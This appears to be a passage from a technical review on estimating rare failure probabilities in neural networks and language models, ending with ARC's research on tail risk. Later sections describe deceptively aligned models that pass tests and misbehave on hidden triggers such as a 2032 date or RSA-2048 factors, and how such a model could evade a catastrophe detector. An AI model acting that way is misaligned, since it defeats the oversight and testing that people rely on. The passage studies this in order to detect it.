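| Zonotopes | 25.0% to 25.1% | 6.6% to 6.7% |

On nine ACAS Xu networks, the zonotope method took 40 to 52 seconds to bound the probability that "clear of conflict" gets the highest score. The upper and lower bounds were 2.0 to 13.6 percentage points apart, about the same gap as ProbStar gives with its usual settings. For network 1,6 the bounds were 0 and 2.0%, while ProbStar's estimate at its most precise setting was 0.0019%. These tests assumed independent inputs with exactly known Gaussian distributions, so the gap comes entirely from the calculation, and a true p-box as input would widen it.

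### Imprecise copulas

Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, allow both the distributions and the dependence to be uncertain. Their method works as follows:

1. Describe each input by an interval belief structure, which is a list of intervals with a range of possible probabilities for each.
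2. Describe the dependence by an imprecise copula, meaning a lower limit $\underline Q$ and an upper limit $\overline Q$ on the unknown copula.
3. Bound the probability of each combination of intervals from the values of $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ at its corners.
4. For a weighted sum, add the intervals in each combination and keep the probability range. Record which combinations contributed to which result, then use that record to build the imprecise copula of the new units.
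5. For a ReLU, replace the negative part of each interval with zero, and merge all the intervals that reach zero or below. The merger is needed because a lump of probability at zero leaves the copula undefined there.
6. Repeat for every layer. At the output, add up the probabilities of the intervals that must fail for the lower limit, and of those that could fail for the upper limit.

To see step 3 at work, take standard normal inputs in the two-input example and suppose the copula lies anywhere between $uv$ and $\min(u,v)$. Cut each input at 0, 2 and 4. The values 2 and 4 correspond to the fractions $r=0.97725$ and $s=0.99997$. The probability that both inputs lie between 2 and 4 is

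$$C(s,s)+C(r,r)-C(r,s)-C(s,r).$$

Its upper limit uses $\overline Q$ for the terms with a plus sign and $\underline Q$ for those with a minus sign, which gives 2.28%. Swapping the two gives a lower limit of 0.045%.

Step 5 merges everything below 2 into one interval from 0 to 2. The network cannot fail if both inputs lie in this interval, which happens with probability at least $r^2=95.5\%$. The failure probability therefore lies between 0.045% and 4.5%. More intervals would narrow this range.

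Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues prove that the limits hold for every distribution compatible with the description. They have not implemented the method, so there are no benchmark results or measured widths. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of units. A layer of 50 units with ten intervals each has $10^{50}$ combinations, and every weighted sum creates more intervals. They expect to need further merging to keep the computation manageable, which would widen the limits again.

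### The worst case within a stated distance

Distributionally robust bounds start from a best guess and consider every distribution within a chosen distance of it. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, reduce the search over all distributions within distance $\delta$ to a problem with one unknown number $\lambda$:

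$$\sup_Q Q(\text{failure})=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+E\Big[\max_z\big(\mathbf 1\{z\text{ fails}\}-\lambda\,d(X,z)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $X$ follows the best-guess distribution and $d$ is the distance between two inputs. The worst distribution comes from moving the inputs closest to failing just over the threshold, until the average movement reaches $\delta$.

In the two-input example, let $d$ be the sum of the absolute changes in $x_1$ and $x_2$. At $\delta=0.01$, the worst case shifts every input with an output between 3 and 4 so that its output crosses the threshold, which raises the failure probability from 0.24% to 1.8%. The worst-case probability is 0.62% at $\delta=0.001$ and 7.7% at $\delta=0.1$.

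The bound becomes far looser in the extreme tail. Birghila and colleagues prove that, for heavy-tailed reference distributions, the worst-case tail eventually depends only on $\delta$ and the type of distance, not on the reference. Similarly, in the example with $\delta=0.01$, the worst-case probability of an output above 8 is 0.27%, compared with 8 in a billion under the best guess. Birghila and colleagues describe the Wasserstein worst case as conservative, and find that the worst-case tail depends more on the reference tail with measures such as relative entropy. In the example, a relative entropy of up to 0.01 allows a failure probability of 1.2%. But relative entropy also has a drawback, as Blanchet and Murthy explain, because it excludes every distribution that gives some probability to inputs with zero probability under the best guess.

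*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can be used for networks with many layers. The method represents the best guess at the input distribution by a limited number of points and runs the network on them. It then calculates a maximum distance between the resulting points and the output distribution, which holds for every input distribution in the original set. The tests include a ten-dimensional system based on a neural network.

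The user still has to choose $\delta$. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets it from the number of samples, so that the set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. This takes a lot of data when there are many inputs. For five inputs, standard results imply that halving $\delta$ requires about 32 times as many samples. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) divides the space into boxes and counts the samples in each. Its guarantee covers only the part of the distribution inside those boxes.

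### Are the bounds too wide to act on?

An engineer who has to show a failure rate below 0.1% learns little from a range of 0 to 15%. Worst-case distributions can also be implausible. If we know only the mean and variance of one variable, its 99% CVaR could be as high as 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for a normal distribution. The CVaR reaches 9.95 only if the variable takes exactly that value 1% of the time and a single value just below the mean otherwise, and no sensor behaves like that.

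An answer can be narrow because someone invented the missing information. In satellite tracking, for example, analysts describe the uncertain distance between two satellites by a normal distribution and calculate the probability of a collision. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) describes a paradox called probability dilution, in which worse data make the satellites look safer. Suppose two satellites collide if they pass within 20 metres, and the best estimate is a direct hit. With a position error of 20 metres in each direction, the calculated probability is 39%. With an error of 2 kilometres, the distribution spreads over a much larger area and the probability falls to 0.005%, so an operator who relies on that number will leave the satellite where it is.

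*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) proves that, for any method that expresses lack of knowledge as a single probability distribution, there are false statements to which the method will often assign high probability. The theorem does not show that these include statements that matter in practice, but in the satellite case they do.

Both sides have a point, and the example suggests how to use the two kinds of answer together. If even the upper limit is acceptable, the missing knowledge does not matter; otherwise, the limits show which knowledge would help most. With each input in the p-box and the dependence unknown, the upper limit is 6.9%. Learning the exact distribution of each input would lower it only to 4.6%, while establishing independence would lower it to 0.52%. Measuring the inputs together would therefore help more than measuring each one more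 precisely, a conclusion we could not draw from the single figure of 0.24%.

Averaging over the possible correlations can give a failure rate that would never occur. If correlations of −0.5 and +0.5 seem equally likely, the average failure probability is 0.53%. But if the same correlation applies to every aircraft in a fleet, the fleet's failure rate will be either 0.0094% or 1.05%.

### After deployment

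An input distribution that was right at the start can become wrong later, as sensors age, weather changes or people use the system differently. If the new distribution stays within a known Wasserstein distance of the old one, some protection carries over. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) derives guarantees that weaken by an amount depending on the size of the shift divided by a safety margin. The same idea gives a simple rule for the example:

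$$P_{\text{new}}(Y>4)\le P_{\text{old}}(Y>4-R)+\frac{\delta}{R}.$$

If the inputs move by $\delta$ on average, at most a fraction $\delta/R$ of them can move further than $R$. With $\delta=0.01$ and a margin of $R=1$, that fraction is 1%, so the limit is 1.8% + 1% = 2.8%. This is looser than the exact worst case of 1.8%, but computing it requires only the old distribution of the output.

Monitoring can reveal broad changes quickly if it measures the right quantity. If the correlation between two inputs rises from 0 to 0.5, a test on about 30 pairs will detect the change 90% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A monitor that checks each input separately will never detect it, because neither input's own distribution has changed. Once engineers have estimated the new distribution, they can reweight old test results as in importance sampling, provided that the old tests covered the inputs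 that are now common.

Changes in the tail take far longer to detect. Detecting a doubling of the failure probability with the same reliability by counting failures requires enough inputs to produce about 13 failures at the old rate. That is about 5,300 inputs in the two-input example, and 13 million for a system that used to fail once in a million inputs. If failure means a wrong answer rather than an extreme output, someone also has to determine the right answer for each of those inputs.

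A new kind of input can go unseen for just as long. After a million inputs without an example of it, its frequency could still be as high as 3 in a million, by the same rule as for samples without failures. That limit holds only if the inputs keep coming from one distribution, so it doesn't cover a condition that begins later or an input that a deceptive system is waiting for.

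## Can rare outputs of language models be estimated?

Researchers can estimate the probability of some rare language model outputs that plain sampling would miss, but so far only in narrow settings. For small models with up to four layers, they have estimated how often a random prompt produces a particular word, down to about one in a billion, with typical errors of a factor of five or more. For models with billions of parameters, they have estimated the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, down to about one in 10,000. They have also forecast this probability for the worst prompt among tens of thousands, usually to within a factor of ten. No published method yet reliably estimates the rate of very rare failures on the prompts people actually send.

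### What changes with text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nothing lies halfway between two tokens, so the small random steps of multilevel splitting and the boxes of branch and bound have no direct counterpart. A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows more than $10^{154}$ different 33-token prompts.

The input distribution is also harder to write down. A sensor's noise may be roughly normal, but no simple formula gives the probability that a user will type a particular prompt. Importance sampling over prompts needs that probability to calculate its weights.

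The answer is usually random as well, because the software draws each token from the probabilities that the model computes. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a prompt $x$ as a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

This distribution, unlike that of prompts, has an exact formula because the model computes every factor. The software can also remove the randomness by always choosing the most probable token.

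Let $r(x)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn answer to prompt $x$ shows the behaviour of interest. The average of $r(x)$ over the input distribution is the failure rate for a random prompt. For a single prompt, $r(x)$ is the share of answers expected to fail if people send that prompt repeatedly. The largest value of $r(x)$ among many prompts is the failure rate for the worst prompt that a deployed model is likely to receive.

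Two hypothetical models show how far these quantities can differ. Model A always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. Model B fails in one answer out of 10,000 on every prompt.

| Failure probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompt, random answer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Random prompt, most probable answer | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| One typical prompt, random answer | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
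| Worst of 100,000 prompts, random answer | Almost certainly 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

A test that checks only the most probable answer to each prompt would miss Model B's failures, even though the model has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 ordinary conversations.

### Rare words from random prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies the case in which only the prompt is random. The experiments used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal digits, English words, and Python code that ends in a colon. The tokens in each prompt are independent, so its probability is easy to calculate, but the prompts are not meaningful sentences.

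The rare event was a chosen target token becoming the model's most probable next token. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion random prompts. Each estimation method could then use about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

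Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The token-gradient method uses the model's gradient to estimate how much each token in each position would raise the target's score, then samples tokens with higher estimates more often. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss tokens that raise the score only in combination. The random-walk method moves from one prompt to another by changing one token at a time, and favours prompts that give the target a high score.

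The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the numbers inside the model and calculates what fraction of that distribution would produce the target. Neither has to find a prompt that produces the target. The simpler one, Gaussian logit difference, measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score on random prompts. It then treats this gap as roughly Gaussian to estimate how often the target would have the highest score.

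### Quadratic logit decomposition

The more elaborate method, quadratic logit decomposition, gets more out of each sample by taking the samples apart and recombining the pieces:

1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts. For each one, record the 512 numbers that the last matrix multiplication turns into token scores.
2. Shift, rescale and mix these numbers so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Call the resulting vectors $u^{(1)},\dots,u^{(n)}$.
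3. Find the region $S$ of vectors for which the target has the highest score, and the shortest vector in it. This vector plays the same role as the design point in structural reliability.
4. Split each $u^{(i)}$ into a part $a^{(i)}$ along the direction of that shortest vector and a remainder $b^{(i)}$.
5. Combine every $a^{(i)}$ with every $b^{(j)}$, and report the fraction of combinations that lie in $S$:

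$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j):a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\in S\big\}.$$

With 65,536 samples, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. For each remainder $b^{(j)}$, the values of $a$ that lead to the target form a single interval. The computer can therefore sort the $a$ values once and quickly count how many fall in each interval, instead of checking every combination.

The same trick works on the two-input example. A run of 100 samples contains no failure 79% of the time. But the inputs are independent, so we can pair each of the 100 values of $x_1$ with each value of $x_2$. On average, about 24 of these 10,000 pairs fail.

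The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. With an even split, the method needs about $1/\sqrt p$ samples instead of $1/p$. For a probability of one in a billion, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. If one part alone decides the outcome, recombining adds nothing. The remainder has 511 dimensions and would usually outweigh a single direction, so Wu and Hilton chose a direction with an especially strong influence on the target.

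The method also assumes that the two parts are independent, but step 2 only makes them uncorrelated. In the version of the two-input example where $x_2$ is randomly either $x_1$ or $-x_1$, recombining the inputs would give a failure probability of 0.24% instead of 1.14%. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, it stopped improving while still worse than importance sampling. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

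### Which method did best

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/\hat p-\ln(p/\hat p)-1$. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so underestimates are penalized more heavily. The table shows average losses over the eight input distributions, and lower is better. The constant is the best single estimate to use for every target. Plain sampling could do about that well at best here.

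| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token gradients | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. The random walk overtook the token-gradient method as models got deeper, probably because deeper models respond more to combinations of tokens. On a second score, based on squared errors of the logarithm, estimates for the four-layer model were typically off by a factor of about 5 for the random walk, 9 for quadratic logit decomposition and 14 for the constant.

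The ranking of the methods varied with the type of prompt. On Spanish text with the four-layer model, quadratic logit decomposition scored 1.77, better than the random walk's 2.19. Quadratic logit decomposition also needs less computation when there are many targets, because it uses the same 65,536 samples for all 256, while importance sampling has to draw new samples for each one.

Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling can fail completely when it is hard to search for inputs that produce the rare output. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its prompt, nobody could find a prompt that produces a given output, but we could still estimate that output's probability well by treating the hash as random.

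### A retest of the benchmark

The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a real user would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment. Both importance sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic logit decomposition did not, but it overestimated probabilities, most strongly for the rarest events.

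Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting on the model's activations, where small steps are possible again. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations and moved samples towards the region where the model outputs the target. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, quadratic logit decomposition did best because of its upward bias. Safety auditors might prefer that bias, but it does not make the estimates more accurate.

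The reference values are also uncertain, because an event with probability one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative error of about 48%. Splitting may also reach internal values that no text would produce. Neither paper tested a model with more than four layers. In practice, a filter could block a single dangerous token.

### Random prompts for commercial models

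Outsiders usually cannot see the internal numbers of commercial models, so *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) places the probability distribution outside the model under test. The method draws a short vector from a Gaussian and turns it into a prompt using the token vectors of a separate open model. It then applies multilevel splitting by making small changes to the vector, with a score such as the length of the reply. The software always picks the most probable token, so only the prompt is random.

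Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate the probability of extremely long replies from ten open models and from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with the model that supplied the token vectors. The method can compare models on the same artificial prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against treating its results as failure rates in deployment.

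### One prompt, many answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fixed the prompt and studied how randomly sampled answers vary. They sent five chat models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safety training, and used another model to judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

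Generating ten thousand answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both probabilities come from the product formula, so this method does not need a distribution over prompts.

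The estimates roughly matched those from 10,000 plain samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000, while 500 plain samples would miss an output that rare 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, on small sets of harmless but leading questions.

The accuracy of the estimates is much less certain for probabilities below 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 plain samples contain only one example on average, and the main comparison left out every request for which they contained none. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low for this comparison to confirm. Mistakes by the judge can also distort the estimates. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate for an event with a true rate of one in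 a million would be about 100 times too high.

Estimates for a single prompt also depend heavily on its wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the worst rewording. Even an exact estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the risk when other users word the same request differently.

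### Later tests with fixed prompts

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. The average estimate differed from the estimate based on 10,000 plain samples by 31%, 44% and 129% for requests in three categories. But the altered model gave harmful answers at most about 1.6 times as often as the original, and less often in two of the categories. The poor results may therefore come from a badly chosen altered model rather than from importance sampling itself.

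Liu and colleagues' method samples only from the original model. It starts many answers, pauses them at set points, and groups them by how likely each seems to end in failure. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total probability unchanged. The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, as in an idealised form of multilevel splitting.

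Its errors in the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%. These events had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so they were not very rare. For the two more common ones, 1,024 plain samples would typically have an error of 16% to 19% in a single run. In a harder test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. There, the most efficient version in the main comparison needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

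Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. They lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt and reused the old samples. Importance sampling had concentrated on the old definition, so its estimate was 58% too low. The estimates from their method that grouped answers by the model's internal numbers were off by only 1% to 2%.

Much rarer events require a reference value that does not depend on counting them. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used events such as the appearance of one chosen token anywhere in an answer. They added up the model's probability for that token at each step of an ordinary answer, until the token appeared or the answer ended. The average of this sum equals the probability of the event, so even answers without the token contribute to the estimate.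 The reference values for the rarest events had an error of about 1%.

With these references, they tested importance sampling on more than 300 events with probabilities down to one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For single-token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to build the altered model. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were off by at most a factor of about 16 in 95% of runs, averaged over these events.

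This is the strongest evidence so far that importance sampling can estimate such low probabilities in generated text. But the reference calculation relies on the events being simple. No single token's probability shows whether an answer is harmful, so nobody has an equally precise reference for the failures that matter most.

Long answers are harder still, because the weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is 1.01, the weight is 1.6 after 50 tokens and about $10^{43}$ after 10,000. Yang and colleagues tested answers of up to 50 tokens, while an AI agent may write many thousands in one task. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to models that reason before answering and to longer conversations, but tested neither extension.

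### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast what a model will do on many prompts from its behaviour on a few hundred. Their method extrapolates the tail of $r(x)$ across prompts:

1. Measure or calculate $r(x)$ for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln r)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities.
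3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of $1/n$, and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts.

Extreme value theory explains the straight line. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has $r=10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $r=10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is then $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

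Most of the tests used requests for instructions to make one of 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the results for large sets. To save computation, they usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword instead of sampling whole answers. They also tested whether a model would choose a misaligned option, such as one that increases its own power, in multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The simpler forecast fits a bell curve to all the scores.

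| Forecast | Extreme value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, specific harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst prompt, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, although 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The extreme value method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Errors were much smaller for misaligned choices, where the probabilities were larger.

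A specific answer is only a stand-in for harmful answers in general, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 to 500 sampled answers per prompt. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten. They were right 75% of the time about whether that prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. Better estimates of $r(x)$ from importance sampling could reduce the computation these tests need.

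Angell and colleagues combined the two ideas. They estimated $r(x)$ for 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. However, the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups, so the test does not measure how well the prediction works for new topics.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the size of their test sets, but deployment requires going much further. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, which is over 2.5 million times the size of a 1,000-prompt test set. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this assumption fails. Past conversations can provide more realistic test prompts, but users who want a harmful answer will change their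 prompts after refusals.

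## Could a network's weights reveal failures that no sample shows?

A network's weights determine how it responds to every input, including inputs that no tester tries, so in principle they could reveal failures that sampling misses. Nobody can yet find such failures reliably from the weights, even in very small trained networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made the most direct attempt. It has published an argument for the approach, serious objections to its own methods, and a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always match sampling. So far, its methods have beaten sampling mostly on random problems, such as networks with random weights.

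### Searching for a distribution instead of an input

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) explains the problem with an imaginary AI assistant for engineers. The model $M$ suggests an action $M(x)$ for each project description $x$. A catastrophe detector $C$ outputs 1 if that action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. For an input distribution $D$, the goal is to estimate

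$$P_{x\sim D}\big(C(M(x))=1\big).$$

If the detector $C$ is also a neural network, $M$ and $C$ together form one larger network, and this probability is the larger network's tail probability. ARC uses "catastrophe" only for events that must never happen, such as the destruction of all life on Earth, and not for accidents such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

The scheme assumes that running the detector on every output after release would take too many resources, so developers have to make the model safe beforehand. The usual method is adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that make the model fail and the developers retrain it until those inputs no longer cause failures. The model may still be unsafe on inputs that the red team never found.

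Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a version that searches for a distribution instead:

1. Adjust $D$ to make the probability of catastrophe as high as possible.
2. At the same time, adjust the weights of $M$ to make that probability as low as possible.

Both steps need an estimate of the probability that still works when a large sample contains no failures.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example in which a distribution that can trigger a failure is easier to find than an input that does. A model checks in every task whether the year is 2032, and behaves well until it is. To trigger the bad behaviour early, testers would have to forge a convincing newspaper from 2032. They do not know details such as who will be president then, but they can fill them in at random. Suppose there are three details, each with 1,000 possible values, and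 only one value of each convinces the model. One forgery in a billion then works, so a sample of a million would almost certainly contain none. But if the weights showed that the harmful behaviour starts when three particular units are on, and that each unit checks one detail, we could calculate the probability as $(1/1000)^3$ without producing the right newspaper.

### Why a deceptive model might have a higher tail probability

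ARC is mainly concerned about deceptively aligned models, which have harmful aims but behave well during training and testing so that people will deploy them. On any ordinary test, such a model gives the same answers as a harmless one.

The Alignment Research Center argues that the two models would still differ in the tail, because even a very capable model will sometimes mistake a test for real use. Suppose this happens once in a billion tests, and the model then does something catastrophic. A million tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it. A harmless model would have a far lower probability of catastrophe, because catastrophic actions are complicated and very unlikely to happen by accident. If that probability were one in $10^{30}$, even an estimate wrong by a factor of 1,000 would be enough to distinguish the models.

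A deceptive model does not need to recognise tests to pass them. It could cause a catastrophe on just one input in a billion, chosen effectively at random. It would then have a 99.9% chance of passing all of a million tests, but would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within ten billion uses after release.

The argument fails if the model misbehaves only after a signal that it can reliably recognize and that testers cannot produce. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A model could behave well until it reads the factors, which it can check by multiplying them. A random guess at one of them has a chance of less than one in $10^{300}$ of being right, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would give training almost nothing to reduce. ARC answers that $D$ must be able to include distributions from which nobody can draw samples. Hilton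 suggests describing such a distribution by a property, for example "all inputs that a given cryptographic function turns into a long string of zeros". Current estimators do not meet this requirement.

### Multiplying rare conditions

The simplest illustration of how structure could help is a detector that fires only when three conditions all hold. In the example from the Alignment Research Center, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the conditions are independent. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

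$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

Plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to produce one catastrophe, whereas about 3 million runs are enough to produce each condition separately. Estimating the probability of each condition with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, while plain sampling would need $10^{20}$ to estimate the probability of the whole event equally well.

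The calculation depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. If two of them can never occur together, it is zero. Even a weak correlation can make the estimate far too low. Suppose one input in 10 million triggers all three conditions at once. Such inputs make up only a tenth of the cases in which each condition holds, but they raise the probability of catastrophe to at least $10^{-7}$, which is 100 billion times the estimate. A sample of 3 million inputs has only a 26% chance of containing one of them.

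Evidence for independence therefore has to come from the structure of the network and the inputs. In the newspaper example, the testers choose the three details independently, so the inputs cannot link them. Nothing guarantees this for real prompts. Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there. He considers this a serious problem and imagines a model that fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also write more untrue ones, and the model's weights need not contain any information about that correlation.

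ARC replies that an estimator needs only as much information about the inputs as the model has learned. If the model has learned a correlation and uses it to choose when to act, the correlation should be somewhere in the weights. This argument works better for deliberate deception than for accidental failure, because a model can fail on a combination of properties without having learned how often they occur together. Matolcsi also says he never managed to pin down what "knowing as much as the model" means.

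### What layer-by-layer estimates forget

The 2024 proposal begins with moment matching and also describes a richer method, which represents the numbers in a layer as a sum of features whose strengths are independent. The method learns each layer's features from the previous layer's, so it doesn't need any sampled failures. But it chooses features that fit the distribution well on average. A feature that signals lethal actions and is almost never active would hardly improve the average fit, so the method could leave it out. How to make the fit sensitive to such features is an open question.

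The Alignment Research Center considers the whole layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. One is that it discards the information about how the network computed each number. Let $h$ be a complicated function that outputs 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, with no visible pattern. A network uses it as follows:

1. The first layer takes $x$, computes $y=h(x)$, and passes on both $x$ and $y$.
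2. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the result equals $y$.

The output is always 1. A layer-by-layer method cannot detect any relation between $x$ and $y$ after the first layer, so it treats $y$ as a coin flip. In the second layer it treats $h(x)$ as another coin flip and estimates that $y$ and $h(x)$ agree half the time. If a catastrophe required 20 such comparisons, each with a different function, to all succeed, the method would estimate its probability at about one in a million when the true probability is 1. Keeping covariances would not help, because a function without a visible pattern has almost no correlation with its input.

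The obvious remedy is to describe all the layers together, so that the method can detect that both layers compute the same thing. The other flaw then appears, because a distribution over all the numbers in a network may include combinations that no input could produce. If the network checks its own calculations for consistency, the method will then predict that the checks sometimes fail, although they never do.

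Suppose we allow only combinations that some input could produce. The estimate is then the exact failure probability for some distribution of inputs, which sounds ideal but rules out sensible guesses. Imagine a family of functions with $N$ possible inputs. Half of the functions never output 1, the other half output 1 for a single input, and telling the two kinds apart takes an impractical amount of computation. For a function drawn at random from this family, a reasonable estimate of the probability of a 1 is

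$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac1N=\tfrac1{2N}.$$

But to estimate a probability above zero, we now need a distribution that includes the failing input. We cannot tell whether one exists, so we have to estimate zero.

ARC concludes that an estimator should track summary statistics, such as means and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution has those values. The statistics may be inconsistent with each other, as long as nobody has found the inconsistency. This avoids the forced zero, but it removes the usual reason for trusting a probability, which is that it comes from a definite distribution.

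### Can the detector be good enough?

The scheme assumes a working catastrophe detector, which ARC does not yet know how to build. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker AI model that people trust. This model would get more time than the stronger one, question the stronger model about each part of its proposal, run experiments, and flag anything the weaker model does not understand.

The Alignment Research Center describes two ways this could fail. The stronger model may be capable of catastrophic actions that the detector cannot recognise, and a deceptive model could restrict itself to those. The detector may also raise false alarms about a harmless model more often than a deceptive model makes mistakes, so the two models would look alike.

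In a discussion with readers, the proposal's author suggested that the detector might need only a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe. If a deceptive model attempts a catastrophe on one input in a billion, such a detector fires with probability $10^{-15}$, and a good enough estimator could still detect that probability. But this works only if false alarms are even rarer.

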